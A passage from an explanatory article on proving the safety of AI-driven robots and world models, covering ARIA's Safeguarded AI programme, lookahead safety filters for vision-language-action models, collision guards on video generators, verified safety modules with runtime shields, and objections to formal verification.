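The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backed these ideas with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such a "gatekeeper".

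By 2026 the goal had changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that this was because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to adapt AI models to the task and moved its £18 million to general tools for writing and checking proofs. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the capabilities in question to arrive soon anyway.

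ARIA no longer prioritises work on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second funding call for systems in which software controls physical processes. Projects from the first call will continue to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. The call that was open until July 2026 covered both verifying and attacking security-critical components. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

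Her two reasons did not include a failure of proofs about physical systems. The revised thesis still lists robots in human environments and aircraft flight among possible applications, but ARIA now treats them as steps to take after software.

### Choosing among imagined futures

Many robots now run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are partly random, so running one several times gives several candidate movements. A world model can then predict what each would do, and the robot carries out one that looks safe. This lookahead filter resembles the gate in the proposal, but it relies on a prediction instead of a proof.

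*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how good the world model has to be. The experiments ran in simulation, so the filter could use an exact copy of the simulator as its world model. Every quarter of a second, the filter simulates the VLA model's first candidate for half a second. If the candidate breaks a safety rule, it simulates 15 more and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all are unsafe, it also tries lifting the arm. An episode counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushes a bystander object more than 5 mm, presses with more than 200 newtons or tilts a carried object too far.

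On LIBERO-10, a set of household tasks, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94% for one VLA model, while the success rate fell from 88% to 83%. Safety improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Even with exact prediction, 6% of the LIBERO-10 episodes were still unsafe. The filter checks only half a second ahead, and in more than 40% of the decisions where the first candidate was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe.

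Bolla then replaced the simulator with learned models. Six networks were trained on simulated outcomes from 46,202 decisions to predict whether a movement would break a rule. The best were good at recognising dangerous situations, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.864, but one network reached this score without being given the proposed movement. It had learned which scenes are dangerous, which doesn't help to choose among 16 movements in the same scene. The five networks that were given the movement scored only 0.551 to 0.560 when ranking candidates within one scene, where guessing gives 0.5.

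This may be partly due to a shortage of useful examples, since only 1,641 of the training decisions offered both safe and unsafe candidates. However, models that explicitly predict the future did no better. Cosmos Policy, which predicts video, located disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm for predicting that nothing would move.

### A few millimetres

In another test, the filter still used the exact simulator but received slightly wrong object positions. At every decision, Bolla shifted each object that the robot wasn't touching by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.45, 0.9 or 2.7 mm along each horizontal axis. The median shifts were 0.53, 1.06 and 3.18 mm.

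The largest shifts removed 34% of the safety gain on LIBERO-10 and 70% on another set of tasks, LIBERO-Spatial. Some of this loss comes from the way the filter counts violations. If a shift makes an object appear to have moved more than 5 mm already, the filter can't flag a new violation for it. With that effect removed, the losses were 21% on LIBERO-10 and 39% on LIBERO-Spatial.

Choosing a safe alternative is much more sensitive to such errors than detecting an unsafe candidate. In saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, with a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still recognised unsafe first candidates almost perfectly. But when it had to replace one, it picked a safe alternative only 61% of the time, compared with 100% with exact positions and 28% when choosing at random.

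A network that read positions from camera images had a median error of 0.56 mm for bystander objects, but the robot's safety rate was 6.5 points lower than when positions were randomly shifted by about the same median distance. This was because a tenth of the network's errors exceeded 3.4 mm, and its errors were larger still for the objects being handled. As with the trajectory predictor, the typical error was a poor guide to the worst errors.

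Choosing among candidates may matter less than the title suggests. When the filter used an exact simulation to test only the first candidate and the lifting movements, it came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate on LIBERO-Spatial and within 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. Neither version is ready for a real robot, because the full check took five to eight seconds when the first candidate was unsafe.

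### A collision check on frozen generators

Interactive video generators are a different kind of world model. When a user presses a key to walk forward, the model draws what the camera would see. In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered six of these generators, with between 8.6 and 35 billion parameters, into walls and other obstacles. On average, the generators passed through the obstacle or made it vanish on 74% of 100 routes.

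The researchers left the generators unchanged and trained a small network, with fewer than two million parameters, on their internal activations. Its training data came from 729 videos made with a game engine, which supplied the true geometry. The network estimates the probability that each of 34 possible motions is safe. If the user's command scores below a threshold, the program replaces it with the closest motion that scores above the threshold, or stops if there is none.

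This reduced the average violation rate from 74% to 16%, but the results varied widely. The rate fell from 89% to 7% for LingBot-World 2.0 and from 95% to 40% for Hy-Nomas. A simpler guard, which estimated depth from the finished frames and stopped before obstacles, had an average rate of about 10%. But it could only stop the camera, whereas the new method can also slide it along a wall. The tests involved no robots. Violations were classified by a program that reconstructs the scene from the video, which was right on 366 of 391 test videos with known outcomes.

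The small network shows why a threshold on a learned score isn't a proof. A proof would have to establish this for every scene and every motion:

```
score ≥ threshold   implies   clearance > 0
```

The statement is false for this network. On recorded footage with known geometry, the network approved between 0.6% and 11.5% of the unsafe commands, depending on the generator, and each of these approvals is a counterexample. A higher threshold would reduce their number, but finding none in a test wouldn't show that none exist. Conformal calibration could turn the score into a stated error rate, but only for scenes like those in the calibration set.

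If the network's clearance estimate were off by at most ε in every scene, an estimate above ε would prove that the way is clear. ε would then be a model error bound like the puck's, but nobody has such a bound for this kind of network.

### From pixels to positions

The puck's state includes its position, so a single inequality describes a collision. A 256-by-256-pixel colour image is a list of 196,608 numbers, and nobody can write an inequality that holds exactly when the image shows a robot touching a post. Many world models compress images into shorter lists called latent vectors, but their entries have no agreed physical meaning either.

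Adding a network that estimates positions from the image would make it possible to write the query. The proof would then be about the estimated positions, so it would need a bound on the estimation error. Bolla's tests included FoundationPose, an established program for locating objects in images. On LIBERO-Spatial, its median error was just over a millimetre. On LIBERO-10, a tenth of its errors for objects the robot had moved were 468 mm or more. A starting box wide enough to allow for such errors would cover much of a table.

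The solver also needs a region to search, which for positions can be a box around the measured values. But most points in a comparable box of pixel values are not pictures of anything the camera could see, so counterexamples may be meaningless noise. A single image may also fit several states, since it doesn't show how fast things are moving or what is behind a cupboard.

### Size, contact and missing error bounds

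dReal already ran out of time on networks with three layers of 64 neurons and two state variables. The Lorenz network that Mathiesen and colleagues needed 89 hours to check had about four million parameters and three inputs. LingBot-World 2.0 has 18.5 billion parameters, over 4,000 times as many. It also starts each stretch of video from random noise and refines it in several passes, so the query would need several copies of the network and a variable for every noise value.

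A smaller model would still have to deal with contact. If the equations are known, contact fits into an SMT query as a choice of cases, much like a ReLU:

```
(gap > 0 and force = 0)   or   (gap = 0 and force ≥ 0)
```

Five objects form ten pairs, so ten steps require a hundred such choices, even without distinguishing sticking from sliding. The numbers in the equations are also uncertain. In a constructed example, a block sliding at 0.5 m/s stops after 42 mm if the friction coefficient is 0.3 and after 47 mm if it is 0.27. A 10% error in friction therefore moves the stopping point by almost the full 5 mm that Bolla's rules allow. In his tests on LIBERO-10, the filter chose worse with a 10% friction error than with a median position error of 9.42 mm.

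Small position errors can matter just as much when they decide whether two objects touch. In the saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, with all the safety rules in force, a median error of a hundredth of a millimetre lowered the share of safe choices from 100% to 82%. A Lipschitz constant that covered such cases would be enormous, and might not exist.

The error bound is therefore the hardest obstacle to remove. A video model has no true equations to be compared with, and no dataset could cover a space with 196,608 dimensions. Faster solvers would help with the size of the network, but they wouldn't help to establish ε.

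### Verifying a small module beside a large one

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) avoid having to verify the large model by giving a small network the final decision. The large model turns the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network, a safety module with two layers of 32 neurons, uses this list and simple sensor readings, such as distances measured by laser, to choose the action.

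The rules refer only to the sensor readings. For example, if the laser measures a short distance ahead, the module must not choose "forward". Each rule has to hold for every list the large model could send, so the model's misreadings and hallucinations can't invalidate the result. A verification tool certifies the module for some of its possible inputs. For the rest, a separate program called a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones.

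| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Time | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom large model | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, VLA model | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

No task had a violation with the shield on. A real robot then made 18 indoor runs with the shield on and had no collisions, whereas it collided in 27.8% of runs with the shield off. Because there were only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield on could still be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence).

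Certification here is a weaker guarantee than an unsat verdict because the tool relies on random samples. It aims to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. A robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often, so its violation rate could be higher. If it spent all its time spread evenly over 1% of the volume, the paper's limit on the violation rate would be 39% for the indoor task with the custom model. The module has only 64 neurons, so an exact verifier could probably check the individual rules.

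Such rules are also claims about the network alone, like those that Katz and colleagues proved for aircraft advisories. Proving that the robot never collides would require a further proof about its motion and sensors. The indoor robot has 11 laser beams covering 180°. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 31 cm apart one metre from the robot, so they could miss a chair leg.

Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't express rules that depend on recognising objects, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table. Two of the four rules in Bolla's tests limit how far objects may move or tilt, and a few distances measured by laser wouldn't be enough to check those.

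### Models built to be checked

Another possibility is to learn a world model in a form that a verifier can handle. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) outlines a research agenda for this. The agent would learn a simplified model of its surroundings and an estimate of how far it departs from reality. A verifier would check the agent's behaviour against the model during and after training.

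In one of Delgrange's examples, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the training data didn't include the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. For unfamiliar surroundings, Delgrange suggests that a language model write a small program describing how they work. A model checker, which examines a formal model's possible behaviours, would test the program and return any errors for correction.

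The agenda is a proposal with no experiments of its own. A program of this kind would be far easier to verify than a video generator, but it would still need data to fit the real warehouse. The robot can't estimate how wrong the model is about forklifts until it encounters some or is told about them.

### Objections and replies

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats are in the physical world. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a program could derive strong guarantees, and even with such rules, data about the starting conditions would rarely be accurate enough. He also doubts that advances in AI will change this soon enough to matter.

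Dalrymple and co-authors accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. They answer that the model needs to describe only what matters for the specification, and that it can include its own uncertainty. Ammann proposes adding monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs, and backup controllers that take over when they don't match.

For motion, this reply is sound when someone can establish the error bound. Mathiesen and colleagues' spacecraft network shows that this is possible for known equations with seven inputs. The reply is much weaker for a robot that handles unfamiliar objects, because that bound is missing. A monitor may help if the robot can stop in time, but it detects a falling glass only after the robot has knocked it over.

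Dickson's point about complexity applies more to other dangers than to motion. Proving that a molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body, whereas a collision is a matter of geometry and mechanics. The starting data are also more manageable, since they consist of a few positions and speeds with known measurement errors, but this holds only for objects that the sensors detect. A child behind a parked van is missing from the starting box unless the model assumes that someone could be there.

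His doubt about help from AI has held up less well, because *LLM2Cert* has since shown that a language model can find many certificates and help to prove them, though only for systems with exact equations. Better proof search reduces the work of verification, but it does not show that the equations describe a particular machine.

Specifications raise a separate difficulty. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. Some requirements on motion are easy to write and check, such as "Stay 0.5 m away", but others are not, such as "Don't put the glass where someone will knock it over".

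A gate can also be too strict to use. The kitchen robot's gate accounts for any path a person could take at up to 2 m/s, so the robot would often have to stop when someone is in the room. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also permits probabilistic guarantees, so the gate could use smaller conformal regions instead, but someone would have to choose an acceptable failure rate.
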